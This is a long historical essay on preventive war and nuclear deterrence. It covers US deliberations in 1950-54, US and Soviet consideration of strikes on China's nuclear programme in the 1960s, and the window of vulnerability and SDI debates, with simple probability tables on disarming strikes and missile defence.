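Washington's response to China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 is important evidence for the cautious phase. American troops were retreating, and there were strong military reasons to attack bases in China. Washington held back, partly because officials feared that a wider war would bring in the Soviet Union before the United States was ready. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a senior official responsible for mobilisation, proposed bombing China and warning Moscow that further aggression would mean atomic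 attack. Truman dismissed the idea in scornful notes on his copy of the proposal.

The United States rearmed quickly. According to *NSC 68 and the Soviet threat* (2009), defence spending rose from 6.9 percent of national output in the 1951 budget year to 12.7 percent in 1952 and 13.8 percent in 1953. The arsenal nearly quadrupled between the end of 1950 and the end of 1953. In February 1953 Eisenhower, the new president, suggested considering tactical atomic weapons in Korea. In March he said the taboo on using them would somehow have to be destroyed, and his government hinted that it might use them to end the war.

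The sequence fits Trachtenberg's argument, but the change may have had other causes. Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to consider using atomic weapons. And in April 1951, before rearmament had produced much, Truman sent bombers with nuclear weapons to Guam in case the Soviet Union entered the war. It is also uncertain how well the threats of 1953 worked, because Stalin died that March, and Holloway regards his death as the main event that ended the fighting.

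Threatening China over Korea was also very different from starting a war with the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1954, Eisenhower declined to bomb the forces besieging a French garrison in Indochina, although the American military position was stronger than ever. Trachtenberg's thesis explains how much risk Washington was willing to take in a crisis better than it explains why no preventive war took place.

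Between 1950 and 1954, the American nuclear stockpile went from about sixty times the size of the Soviet one to about eleven times, while the United States became far more able to destroy the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore feel both stronger and more threatened. A state's relative advantage can shrink while an attack becomes more feasible, so the temptation to attack may be strongest well after the advantage has begun to shrink.

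### Eisenhower asks the question himself

The hydrogen bomb made the decline look more serious. The United States tested its first full design in November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953. Between the two tests, Eisenhower set up Project Solarium, in which three teams each argued for a different policy towards the Soviet Union. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, circulated summaries in his *Memorandum to the National Security Council* (1953). One team held that time had been working against the United States and proposed a campaign to break up the Soviet bloc, at a higher risk of general war. None of the teams was instructed to argue for a preventive attack.

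Eisenhower came closer to that option on his own. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy*, a collection of official papers, includes his September 1953 memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, which Powell quotes on the endless cost of the arms race. In it he went on to say that if the burden became that heavy, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment it could choose.

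Eisenhower was working through the implications of an argument, and he did not order anyone to prepare such a war. The New Look, which he approved the next month, was meant to make staying ready cheaper by relying more on nuclear retaliation and less on expensive conventional forces, so that the United States could afford to keep waiting. Still, the memorandum shows that the case for preventive war had reached the president and that he took it seriously.

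Military staffs also pressed for preventive war. An Air Force study of August 1953 warned of a coming national crisis, and in 1954 a planning group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the nation's founding principles.

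The planned attack had become far more destructive in the five years since the Harmon study. MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* describes a briefing at which Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, showed how it would leave nearly all of Russia "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours". One officer asked General Curtis LeMay, the force's commander, how such plans fitted the declared national policy.

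In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) repeated their view that it was very unrealistic to expect any disarmament agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security. If they were right, the United States could not stop the Soviet build-up by negotiation or any other peaceful means. At a National Security Council meeting that month, Eisenhower asked whether the country should then get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said he was not raising the question lightly.

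Eisenhower seems to have decided against preventive war. He told senior officers that same month to imagine the aftermath of victory, with a starving, ruined territory from the Elbe to the Pacific that nobody could govern. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, although several people had already proposed one to his government.

The formal rejection of preventive war came in NSC 5440, a draft of basic security policy that the National Security Council (1954) received from its planners in December. The planners saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power: agreements acceptable to both sides, or large-scale military action. Starting such action was not acceptable to the United States or its major allies. A later paragraph rejects preventive war by name, along with any act meant to provoke a war. The policy received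 final approval in January 1955, and a Council report from later in the decade repeats the rejection.

### Why the United States held back

Documents support each of the usual explanations, and officials often gave several reasons at once. They did not need to decide which mattered most, so historians have to infer it.

Lack of capability best explains why the United States did not wage preventive war in the early years. In the Harmon study and the Offtackle plan, professional soldiers concluded that bombing would not win the war, and Nitze's group put that conclusion first among its objections to preventive war. Trachtenberg does not treat the rejection in NSC 68 as final, partly because this objection would weaken as the bombers became more powerful. By 1954 the bombers were more powerful, but preventive war was still unacceptable. Attackers could never be sure of finding every Soviet bomb,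 though they could now do the Soviet Union serious harm.

Fear for Western Europe lasted through the whole period and fits more of the years and documents than any other explanation. In the text of NSC 68 reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Joint Chiefs estimated that Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe in 1950, except perhaps for Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. By 1954 the planners were also warning that Soviet aircraft could inflict widespread devastation on America's major allies. Throughout the period, the United States could not attack without exposing the countries it was defending to Soviet attack.

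The allies also constrained Washington, which needed their consent because American bombers depended on foreign bases, above all in Britain. When Truman gave the impression in November 1950 that he might use the atomic bomb in Korea, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington for reassurance. In 1954, American planners expected the allies to be more reluctant than the United States to run serious risks of war.

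*Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes a further European worry. A strong neighbour may be tempted to attack a weaker, rearming country before its new forces are ready. Countries in that position wanted American troops to stay in Europe and protect them. The Soviet Union could also see a closing window, and if the United States had tried to exploit its own, it would have given Moscow a strong reason to act.

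The moral objection is the hardest to judge. It appears in secret papers as well as in speeches, so it was more than public relations. Advocates of preventive war also took care to avoid the charge of aggression. Forrestal wrote of "retaliation" against an attack that had not happened, and Anderson called the first strike defensive. This suggests that their colleagues felt some reluctance about attacking first.

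In his memoirs, Truman wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace" and that the nation plainly did not believe in preventive war. Gentile thinks Truman was imposing later ideas of deterrence on years when the planners had thought mainly about winning. But the broadcast of September 1950 shows that Truman took this position publicly at the time.

Silverstone has argued elsewhere that a norm against preventive war restrained Truman and Eisenhower, while Trachtenberg gives power and timing more weight. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the question from 1945 to 1955. The government probably would not have kept returning to the idea for so long if morality had ruled it out from the start. The moral objection was also narrow. The same officials were prepared to burn Soviet cities once a war had begun, NSC 68 allowed preemption, and American officials considered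 attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. Moral reluctance probably made preventive war harder to propose and easier to refuse, but it probably would not have prevented an attack by itself if officials had expected to lose little.

Officials also hoped that time might be on their side. Nitze's group thought that steady Western growth could change the Soviet system from within. Planners in 1954 noted that American productive capacity would still be more than twice the Soviet level in 1959, and they hoped for a long armed truce followed by a peaceful settlement. This hope gave leaders an alternative to fighting or submitting, but it was more a policy than a confident belief. NSC 68 describes the existing trends as ominous and says that only a large effort could reverse them.

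By late 1954 the planners could also foresee mutual deterrence, in which each side would be strongly inhibited from starting a general war. They expected that even after the Soviet Union became able to strike a crippling blow, the United States could still inflict equal or greater damage as long as it protected its retaliatory forces. Leaders feared the loss of superiority less once they believed they could live with mutual deterrence.

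### From the atomic lead to a missile shield

The United States in these years was most like a country that has built a missile shield and sees that its rival will soon regain the ability to retaliate. It could hurt the Soviet Union far more than the Soviet Union could hurt it, and it expected to lose this advantage. It was never about to lose its own ability to retaliate, as the rival of a shield builder might be. American restraint is therefore better evidence about whether a shield builder would attack before its advantage ends than about whether a rival would attack for fear of losing its deterrent.

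The most useful lesson for the builder is that a shield cannot stop every kind of retaliation. Judging by bomb counts alone, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union almost safely in 1950, but the Soviet army could have occupied Western Europe in response. A modern builder might intercept every missile aimed at its own cities and still leave its allies open to attack by shorter-range missiles or by armies. It will hesitate to strike first if it cares about those allies as much as Washington cared about Western Europe, or if it needs their territory for its radars and bases. A builder that could manage without allies would have one less reason to wait.

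The American case is less reassuring about how a rival facing an effective shield would act. Truman and Eisenhower could rearm, and they expected to keep a powerful retaliatory force whatever the Soviet Union did. The rival might find that more missiles no longer helped. If so, it could not rely on rearming, which had made waiting tolerable for the United States. It would also have fewer reasons to expect a return to balance. In 1954 American planners knew of no defence against the intercontinental missiles they expected both sides to have by about 1963, so they could assume that the coming vulnerability would be mutual.

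American planners had time to revise their policy several times and to discover that some of their fears were exaggerated. More than five years passed between the first Soviet atomic test and the final approval of NSC 5440, and even then the planners thought a crippling Soviet blow was up to five years away. NSC 68's danger date of 1954 passed without a Soviet attack. A shield that removed a rival's last hundred surviving warheads within a year or two would leave far less time to reconsider.

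Soviet behaviour during the American nuclear monopoly suggests how a threatened rival might act short of war. Stalin feared that the United States would use the bomb to pressure him, and he responded with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway finds that the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because Stalin did not want to look easy to intimidate. A state that hopes its partly built defence will make negotiations easier may find its rival similarly unwilling to compromise.

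A state building a shield also has to consider how its internal debate looks from outside. Anderson and Matthews said in public what other officials were writing in secret, and Soviet leaders could not be sure whether the two men spoke for the government. The planners of 1954 warned, in a bracketed passage (brackets usually marked wording still in dispute), that Soviet leaders who concluded that the United States was bent on aggressive war "may feel that they have no choice but to initiate war themselves". They recommended making it clear, in words and conduct, that the United States did not intend to provoke a war. A state building a shield would find this harder to show through conduct than in words, because building the shield alarms its rival.

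## The Soviet Union and China in 1969

American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear plants several years before Soviet officials began to threaten one. Both governments had large arsenals and were watching a hostile state acquire its first nuclear weapons, but neither attacked the plants. The Soviet case is more relevant to a defensive transition because by 1969 China had a few weapons that might have survived a strike.

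### The American plans of 1963 and 1964

The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to give China a prototype atomic bomb. It broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers a year later, as Gerson (2010) recounts in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the US Defense Department. China continued developing the bomb without Soviet help.

The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, published many of the American papers on how to respond to China's nuclear program, with an article by its analysts William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to President Kennedy that the United States and the Soviet Union together might "compel China to stop nuclear development". Paul Nitze, whose group had rejected preventive war in NSC 68, was by then at the Defense Department and asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept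 a ban on nuclear tests.

The Joint Chiefs' study of April 1963, which General LeMay signed as acting chairman, covered options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. The Chiefs thought joint measures with Moscow offered the best chance of success and warned that even open military force might not work. Because the purpose was to force China into an agreement, the plan was already as much about coercion as prevention.

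In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised the subject of China over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would not discuss it, partly because Moscow objected to American plans for sharing nuclear weapons with allies.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack in a series of papers. He thought a nuclear China might be less dangerous and less reckless than people feared. Destroying the plants would give India, and perhaps later Japan, less reason to build a bomb. But the United States could not be sure of destroying them all, and China could rebuild. Johnson would consider an attack only as part of a response to major Chinese aggression. George Rathjens, of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later disputed his conclusions, arguing that even a small Chinese nuclear force could do terrible damage.

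In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear facilities but still thought joint action with Moscow might be possible. Bundy met Dobrynin again at the end of the month, and China tested its first bomb in October. The bomb used uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium. They had also misjudged the progress of China's uranium enrichment plant, so an attack based on their intelligence might have focused on the wrong target.

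### From Zhenbao to Xinjiang

By the late 1960s China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over communist doctrine, leadership of the communist movement and a border that Beijing said the tsars had imposed on China. In August 1968 Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow then claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries. Chinese leaders worried that China might be next.

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri river. The next morning a smaller party marched across the ice to draw out the Soviet border guards, and the Chinese opened fire. Gerson gives the official Soviet count of 31 dead, while *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) puts the number at about 50.

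Gerson believes that Mao Zedong, China's leader, wanted to deter further Soviet pressure. According to the CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1970), Mao was asserting a claim to disputed land and gambling that the Soviets would not escalate. In either case, he misjudged them. Soviet leaders saw that China had attacked a far stronger state and concluded that it might do so again. The Soviets probably started the second battle, on 15 March, which lasted nine hours. They used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and fired some 10,000 artillery rounds. They also put their nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days.

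At about the same time, a Soviet radio station warned Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that Mao had no rockets able to carry nuclear warheads. When Western newspapers reported a nuclear threat, Moscow dismissed the reports as a false rumour. Soviet officials repeated this pattern all year, making threats through the press or radio, denying them, and offering to talk.

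China rebuffed the Soviet offers at first. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. After Moscow made two formal proposals, Beijing told it to calm down and wait for a reply. Beijing replied in May that Moscow must first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had already told Mao that the Soviets were putting on "an empty show of strength".

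The threats then became more specific. In April Kosygin's son-in-law told Americans in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. An editor at the newspaper Izvestiya asked an American official how Washington would respond to an attack on China, and learned that Washington would oppose it. Beijing complained publicly about such inquiries. Yet on 11 July four senior Chinese marshals advised that a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Mao seems to have agreed.

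A clash on 13 August in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, made him reconsider. Gerson describes a Soviet ambush that killed 38 Chinese soldiers. In the CIA version, about 100 Chinese troops had crossed the border and were digging in on two hills, and the Soviets attacked when the troops refused to leave. The location was also alarming because some of China's nuclear facilities were in Xinjiang.

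### Ten weeks of alarm

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington whom Burr identifies as a KGB officer, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department. He asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman, a Vietnam specialist, said that he couldn't predict exactly, but that the United States would be concerned and would want to stay out. Six years earlier, at Bundy's lunch with Dobrynin, the United States had sounded out the Soviet Union about China's nuclear program.

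On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe how they would react to such a strike. He did not mention the approach to the United States.

Gerson thinks this disclosure convinced Beijing that the danger was real and set off the war preparations that began the same day. It probably did add to the fear, but it may have come too late to prompt the first Chinese order, which is dated 27 August. American newspapers carried the story on the 28th, and Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington. Zhou had also told a Pakistani visitor some weeks earlier that he feared a preemptive Soviet attack. The Xinjiang clash may have influenced the order more than Helms's disclosure did.

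The Chinese government told city dwellers to dig shelters and store food, and planned to move people and important industries out of the cities. An order on 28 August also mobilised the border provinces and told the factions of the Cultural Revolution to stop fighting. Mao also wanted tighter control at home, so these measures do not show exactly how frightened he was.

Kosygin flew to Beijing on 11 September and met Zhou at the airport. Chinese leaders had worried that his aircraft might carry commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia, and Mao had moved troops to the airport. Zhou told Kosygin that Moscow must know how small China's nuclear force was, and that China was too busy at home to want a war. But he said that if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end.

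Kosygin said that Moscow did not want war, but when Chinese leaders studied the minutes, they noticed that he had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior official had met him on his return, and concluded that he had not been speaking for his government. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, decided that the visit had been cover for a surprise attack. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of an attack on China's test site only after it had happened.

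China carried out two nuclear tests that month, the second of a thermonuclear device, but waited until October to announce them. It also agreed to border talks, but this didn't calm its leaders. Lin expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day, and had aircraft dispersed and runways blocked. When nothing happened, the leaders took this as a sign that the attack was still to come, and expected it on 20 October, when the talks were due to start.

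Mao left Beijing for Wuhan and Lin left for Suzhou, while other officials moved into protected command posts in western Beijing. On 18 October Lin issued a set of orders, including one for the missile force to prepare for launch. According to Gerson, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin refused to sleep until the Soviet negotiators' aircraft had landed. The talks opened on 20 October.

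### Was Moscow about to attack?

American officials disagreed at the time about how likely a Soviet attack on China was. In a national intelligence estimate of 12 August, analysts saw "some chance" that Moscow might think it could strike China's nuclear and missile sites, and cited recent signs that it was preparing to act. They still did not think an attack likely, since both governments wanted to avoid a full-scale war. Allen Whiting, a China scholar who had seen secret intelligence on Soviet deployments, was more worried and told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that an attack was becoming more likely.

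William Rogers, the secretary of state, wrote to Nixon on 10 September that Davydov was very unlikely to know what Soviet leaders were discussing. He thought the questions were "curiosities rather than signals", and put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". A one in five chance would fit that estimate, and would still be extremely dangerous because the target had nuclear weapons.

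Kissinger did not believe the Soviets would ask such questions lightly, but he added that this did not mean they intended to attack. His memoirs also mention a halt in Soviet air force flights in the Far East in late August. Such a halt can precede an attack. The CIA study dates a halt in all Soviet air force flights to the first ten days of August and says it was meant to improve readiness. If these were the same halt, the CIA's dates would mean it ended before Davydov asked his question.

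The most direct evidence that Moscow considered a strike comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. In his memoir he says that after the March ambush the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton weapons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war. He thought a few bombs would hardly destroy a country the size of China, and that the Chinese would then fight on without limit.

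Shevchenko is an imperfect witness. In September 1969 he told an American diplomat that the Chinese were wrong to think Moscow would not use large nuclear weapons, but Burr points out that Shevchenko presents himself as much less hawkish in his memoir.

The CIA study reports no evidence that any member of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, advocated a strike as a specific course of action. Grechko didn't join the Politburo until 1973, so this doesn't strictly contradict the story about him, but it makes it less likely that his idea got far.

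The CIA analysts also made a good argument that a government that needed to know how Washington would respond to an attack would have sounded out ministers and heads of state. Soviet ambassadors had made serious approaches at that level in March, but the questions about bombing China came from journalists, a relative of the premier and an embassy official at lunch. The American embassy in Moscow added that it would have expected the Soviet government to do more to prepare its people for a war. France's foreign minister told Nixon that the Soviets were trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate.

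Coercion explains more of the evidence, including the repeated offers of talks and the easing of the threats once talks began. Gerson reaches the same conclusion and finds no available evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. He thinks Moscow may have given more thought to bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. Both explanations can also be true of the same action, since a practice raid prepares crews for an attack and frightens the target. Soviet planners probably had a strike among their options, but the leadership probably never came close to choosing it.

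Russian records could settle much of this, but Gerson noted in 2010 that the central archives in both Russia and China remained difficult to use. Historians still lack records of the Politburo discussions that would confirm or refute Shevchenko's account, and they do not know whether anyone told Davydov what to ask. They rely heavily on memoirs and on reports of what Soviet officials told foreigners. A campaign of threats would have distorted those reports in particular, because it would have included frightening remarks to foreigners.

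### The story of the 130 cities

In 2010 a Chinese magazine claimed that the United States had prevented the attack. According to the magazine, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had signed a secret order to prepare nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. If that were true, an American guarantee would explain Soviet restraint, and we could learn little from the case about China's own ability to deter an attack.

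The available archives do not support the story. Kissinger wanted to lean towards China in small ways, such as trade, but he told colleagues that supporting China outright would be "practically to declare war on the USSR". Washington decided to stay neutral. Gerson found only one reference to American nuclear forces in these discussions, a recommendation to raise their alert level if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons against China.

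Some officials even saw possible advantages in a Soviet attack. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war was "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger feared that an impression of strong American support might encourage Moscow to attack. At the end of September he asked Nixon to let the State Department draft guidance deploring reports of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon initialled the request, but Burr could not tell whether it went any further.

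### What the threats achieved

Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear compellence, which means using a nuclear threat to make another government do something it has been refusing to do. China entered talks, dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the treaties were unequal, and stopped its border probes for a time. When it agreed to negotiate on 7 October, it explicitly mentioned the danger of a raid on its nuclear sites, and CIA analysts wrote a month later that Beijing had "flinched".

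The success was limited, and the two countries took several decades to reach a final border agreement. Chinese negotiators initially asked for Soviet withdrawals that included removing all troops from the city of Khabarovsk, a proposal the CIA analysts did not consider serious. China also kept its nuclear weapons and continued to develop them, so the threats did not stop the shift in power that worried Moscow.

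China risked little by talking and could stop whenever it liked. Giving up its weapons would have left it helpless against the next threat, with only Soviet promises to protect it, and Chinese leaders did not trust those promises even about an airport meeting. This is the commitment problem from the bargaining models, and it limits what a preventive threat can achieve. A rival that threatened to attack a partly built missile defense might similarly get the builder to discuss a limit on interceptors, but would find it much harder to get the system dismantled.

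The threats also hurt the Soviet Union diplomatically, because fear of it gave China a reason to seek better relations with the United States. In October 1969 Washington let Beijing know, through Pakistan, that it was withdrawing its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. China answered by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Nixon and Kissinger wanted this opening anyway, but the Soviet threats made China more receptive. Bismarck had worried that an attack on France would unite other powers against Germany, and in 1969 the mere threat of a Soviet attack helped bring China and the United States together.

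### The last few weapons

In late August 1969, State Department analysts gave several reasons why Moscow might not attack China. It could not be sure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons, China would rebuild, and the strike might start a long and possibly total war. In 1964, before China had tested a nuclear weapon, Robert Johnson had raised the first two objections to an American attack.

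American intelligence credited China with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. That looks like an easy target for a superpower, but the attacker has to destroy every weapon, and small chances of failure add up. If an attack on any one weapon succeeds with probability q, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying all n weapons is qⁿ:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 destroyed | All of 20 destroyed | All of 50 destroyed |
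|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

These figures hold only if the attacker knows where every weapon is. If there is a one in four chance that an eleventh weapon is hidden, even a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the other ten gives only a 68 percent chance of destroying every weapon.

A surviving missile might also fail or miss. If each survivor has a 50 percent chance of hitting a city, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten weapons still has a 40 percent chance of losing at least one city. Most governments would consider that far too great a risk to take to stop a neighbour's nuclear programme. A small and vulnerable arsenal can therefore deter even an attacker that expects to succeed, because it could not accept the consequences of falling slightly short.

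A thin missile defence that stopped four fifths of the missiles launched in retaliation would cut the chance of losing a city from 40 to about 10 percent. The Soviet Union had no nationwide shield in 1969, but a state with one could be tempted by an attack that Moscow had good reason to avoid. The rival could restore the 40 percent risk by having 50 weapons instead of 10, provided the attacker and the defence were as effective against the larger force as against the smaller one.

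It is harder to show that fear of a few surviving Chinese weapons held Moscow back in 1969. According to Gerson, most Soviet military specialists did not expect China's arsenal to survive a first strike. Chinese leaders had little faith in it either. In November 1968, Mao told an Australian communist that China was, in a sense, "still a non-nuclear power". Uncertainty about whether any weapons would survive appears much more clearly in the writings of American analysts than in the Soviet evidence.

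Both sides paid more attention to the Chinese army. Beijing warned that a strike on its nuclear sites would lead to a "people's war", in which hundreds of millions of Chinese would fight the Soviet Union for years. Shevchenko describes Soviet leaders as terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. Such an attack could have threatened Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the Trans-Siberian Railway, and some officials in Moscow wanted to bury nuclear mines along the border. A missile shield could not have stopped such an invasion, just as it could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe around 1950. A rival without such an army depends much more on its surviving missiles.

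### The danger in the alert

Moscow wanted to frighten China into negotiating, but it couldn't control how frightened China became. In March the threats had almost no effect. By October they had led Chinese leaders to order launch preparations, a reaction that Gerson thinks went well beyond what Moscow had intended or expected.

The alert created risks of its own. Lin gave the order without Mao's prior approval, though he insisted that Mao must personally authorise any launch. One of Lin's aides feared that a single missile fired by mistake could start a world war, and suggested adding words to limit the order. Mao was in Wuhan and Lin was in Suzhou, hundreds of kilometres away, so control over the weapons depended on communications that an attack might have cut. The order also included a type of missile that was not yet operational, so Lin, the defence minister, apparently did not know exactly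 what his forces could fire.

The Soviets might also have detected the preparations and concluded that China was about to launch. They would then have had a reason to preempt, even if they had never planned a preventive strike. A government that threatens a preventive attack as a bluff may therefore create an emergency in which it feels obliged to attack. The danger would be greater with a partial shield, because its builder would have less reason to wait and make sure.

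China did not strike first, even though for several weeks its leaders believed a nuclear attack might be only days away and doubted that their missiles would survive it. In Canavan's model of a strong side facing a weak one, the weak side strikes first in this position if it gets the chance. China instead moved its leaders out of the capital, prepared its missiles and waited. Firing a few missiles would have guaranteed the destruction its leaders feared and done little to limit it.

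China had also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and it could still hope to outlast an invader on the ground. A rival with several hundred missiles could do far more damage by striking first than China could. If the rival had no large army to fall back on, it would also have less to gain by waiting.

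## The Strategic Defense Initiative: a defensive transition that was planned but not completed

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), is the closest historical match to a defensive transition, because a superpower openly proposed a defence that might cancel its rival's deterrent. The United States never built that defence, so nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have behaved during its deployment. But American strategists debated at length how to get through such a transition safely, and Soviet papers now show much of what Moscow planned to do.

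Reagan spoke near the end of a scare in which many Americans believed that they were about to lose part of their own deterrent.

### The window of 1979 to 1983

The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 land-based warheads a year. American analysts worried that these warheads would become accurate enough to destroy the roughly 1,000 American missiles in silos. By the late 1970s, many assumed that Moscow could soon destroy about 90 percent of those missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checks this claim against Soviet records.

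Even without its land-based missiles, the United States could still destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value with its submarines and bombers. But critics of the SALT II arms treaty argued that only the land-based missiles could hit Soviet silos. Without them, a president could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. They concluded that the president might not retaliate at all, so Moscow could push harder in every dispute. The critics expected this window of vulnerability to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s. Paul Nitze, whose group had named 1954 as the year of danger in NSC 68, helped to popularise comparisons of what each side would have left after a first strike.

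At the time, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* noted that Henry Kissinger foresaw five to seven dangerous years, but that no Soviet authority had ever endorsed the idea.

Everything depended on accuracy. Analysts measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is

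1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose R is 300 metres, and the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. Every warhead works.

| Soviet missiles | CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, from Soviet records | 675 m | 13% | 760 |
| Improved missiles, from Soviet records | 375 m | 36% | 410 |
| Improved missiles, as the US estimated them | 250 m | 63% | 140 |

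The CEPs are midpoints of the ranges that Podvig reports. American intelligence estimated the CEP of the improved missiles, which the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres. An error of little more than a hundred metres determines whether an attack would destroy nearly all of the targeted force or leave enough of it to destroy a country.

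Using the actual mix of Soviet missiles, Podvig calculates that it took Moscow until 1991 to barely reach the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier. Even this may overstate Soviet capability, because the test flights he relies on covered about 6,300 kilometres, and in a real attack the missiles would have had to fly 8,000 or more.

His main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. Test results are better evidence of what the missiles could do than of what Soviet leaders wanted, because a government can want a capability it has failed to build. But Moscow's priorities also suggest that it was not planning to strike first. It dropped a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, while spending heavily on mobile missiles, stronger silos and command systems that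 could work after an attack.

A presidential commission under General Brent Scowcroft largely ended the American debate in April 1983, two weeks after Reagan's speech. It judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible, partly because of timing. Missiles from Soviet submarines could reach bomber bases in about half the time that land-based missiles needed to reach the silos. If Moscow launched both at once, the explosions at the bomber bases would warn the missile crews. If it delayed the submarine launch so that all the missiles arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off. The commission then recommended putting the new MX missile into existing silos, which critics had for years called indefensible.

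In interviews published in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet officers recalled satellite photographs of American silos that were lightly protected and close together. They had reasoned that missiles that could not survive an attack must be meant for striking first. The weakness that made Americans afraid of being disarmed therefore also made the Soviets afraid of being attacked.

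The Soviet land-based force was more exposed than Washington believed. American intelligence estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet missiles in silos could survive an American first strike. According to Podvig, the real figure in 1979 was about 300, and it fell as American missiles improved. American estimates of how much blast pressure the silos could withstand started at 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest silos could withstand only 1,500, and two fifths could withstand no more than 150. Moscow also had missiles on submarines and, from 1985, on trucks. Still, when Reagan proposed to intercept Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to worry about its silos.

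### The case for a managed transition

Neither superpower had ever fully accepted that it must remain vulnerable. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne, 2017) finds that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, yet both governments kept looking for a way to end their vulnerability. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) attributes the revival of the American search after the mid-1970s to a conservative turn in politics, fear of Soviet forces and advances in defensive technology.

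Keith Payne and Colin Gray argued for a managed transition in a 1984 article, *Nuclear Policy and the Defensive Transition*. Gray also argued for it in testimony to Congress, reprinted in *In Honor of Colin S. Gray* (2026). He granted that deterrence was very unlikely to fail on any given day. But he said the United States might have to deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for a hundred years, and that anyone who called the existing system good enough was guessing that it would never break down. (With a hypothetical risk of one in 200 each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 39 percent.) He argued that defences would make an attack harder to plan and would save lives if one came anyway.

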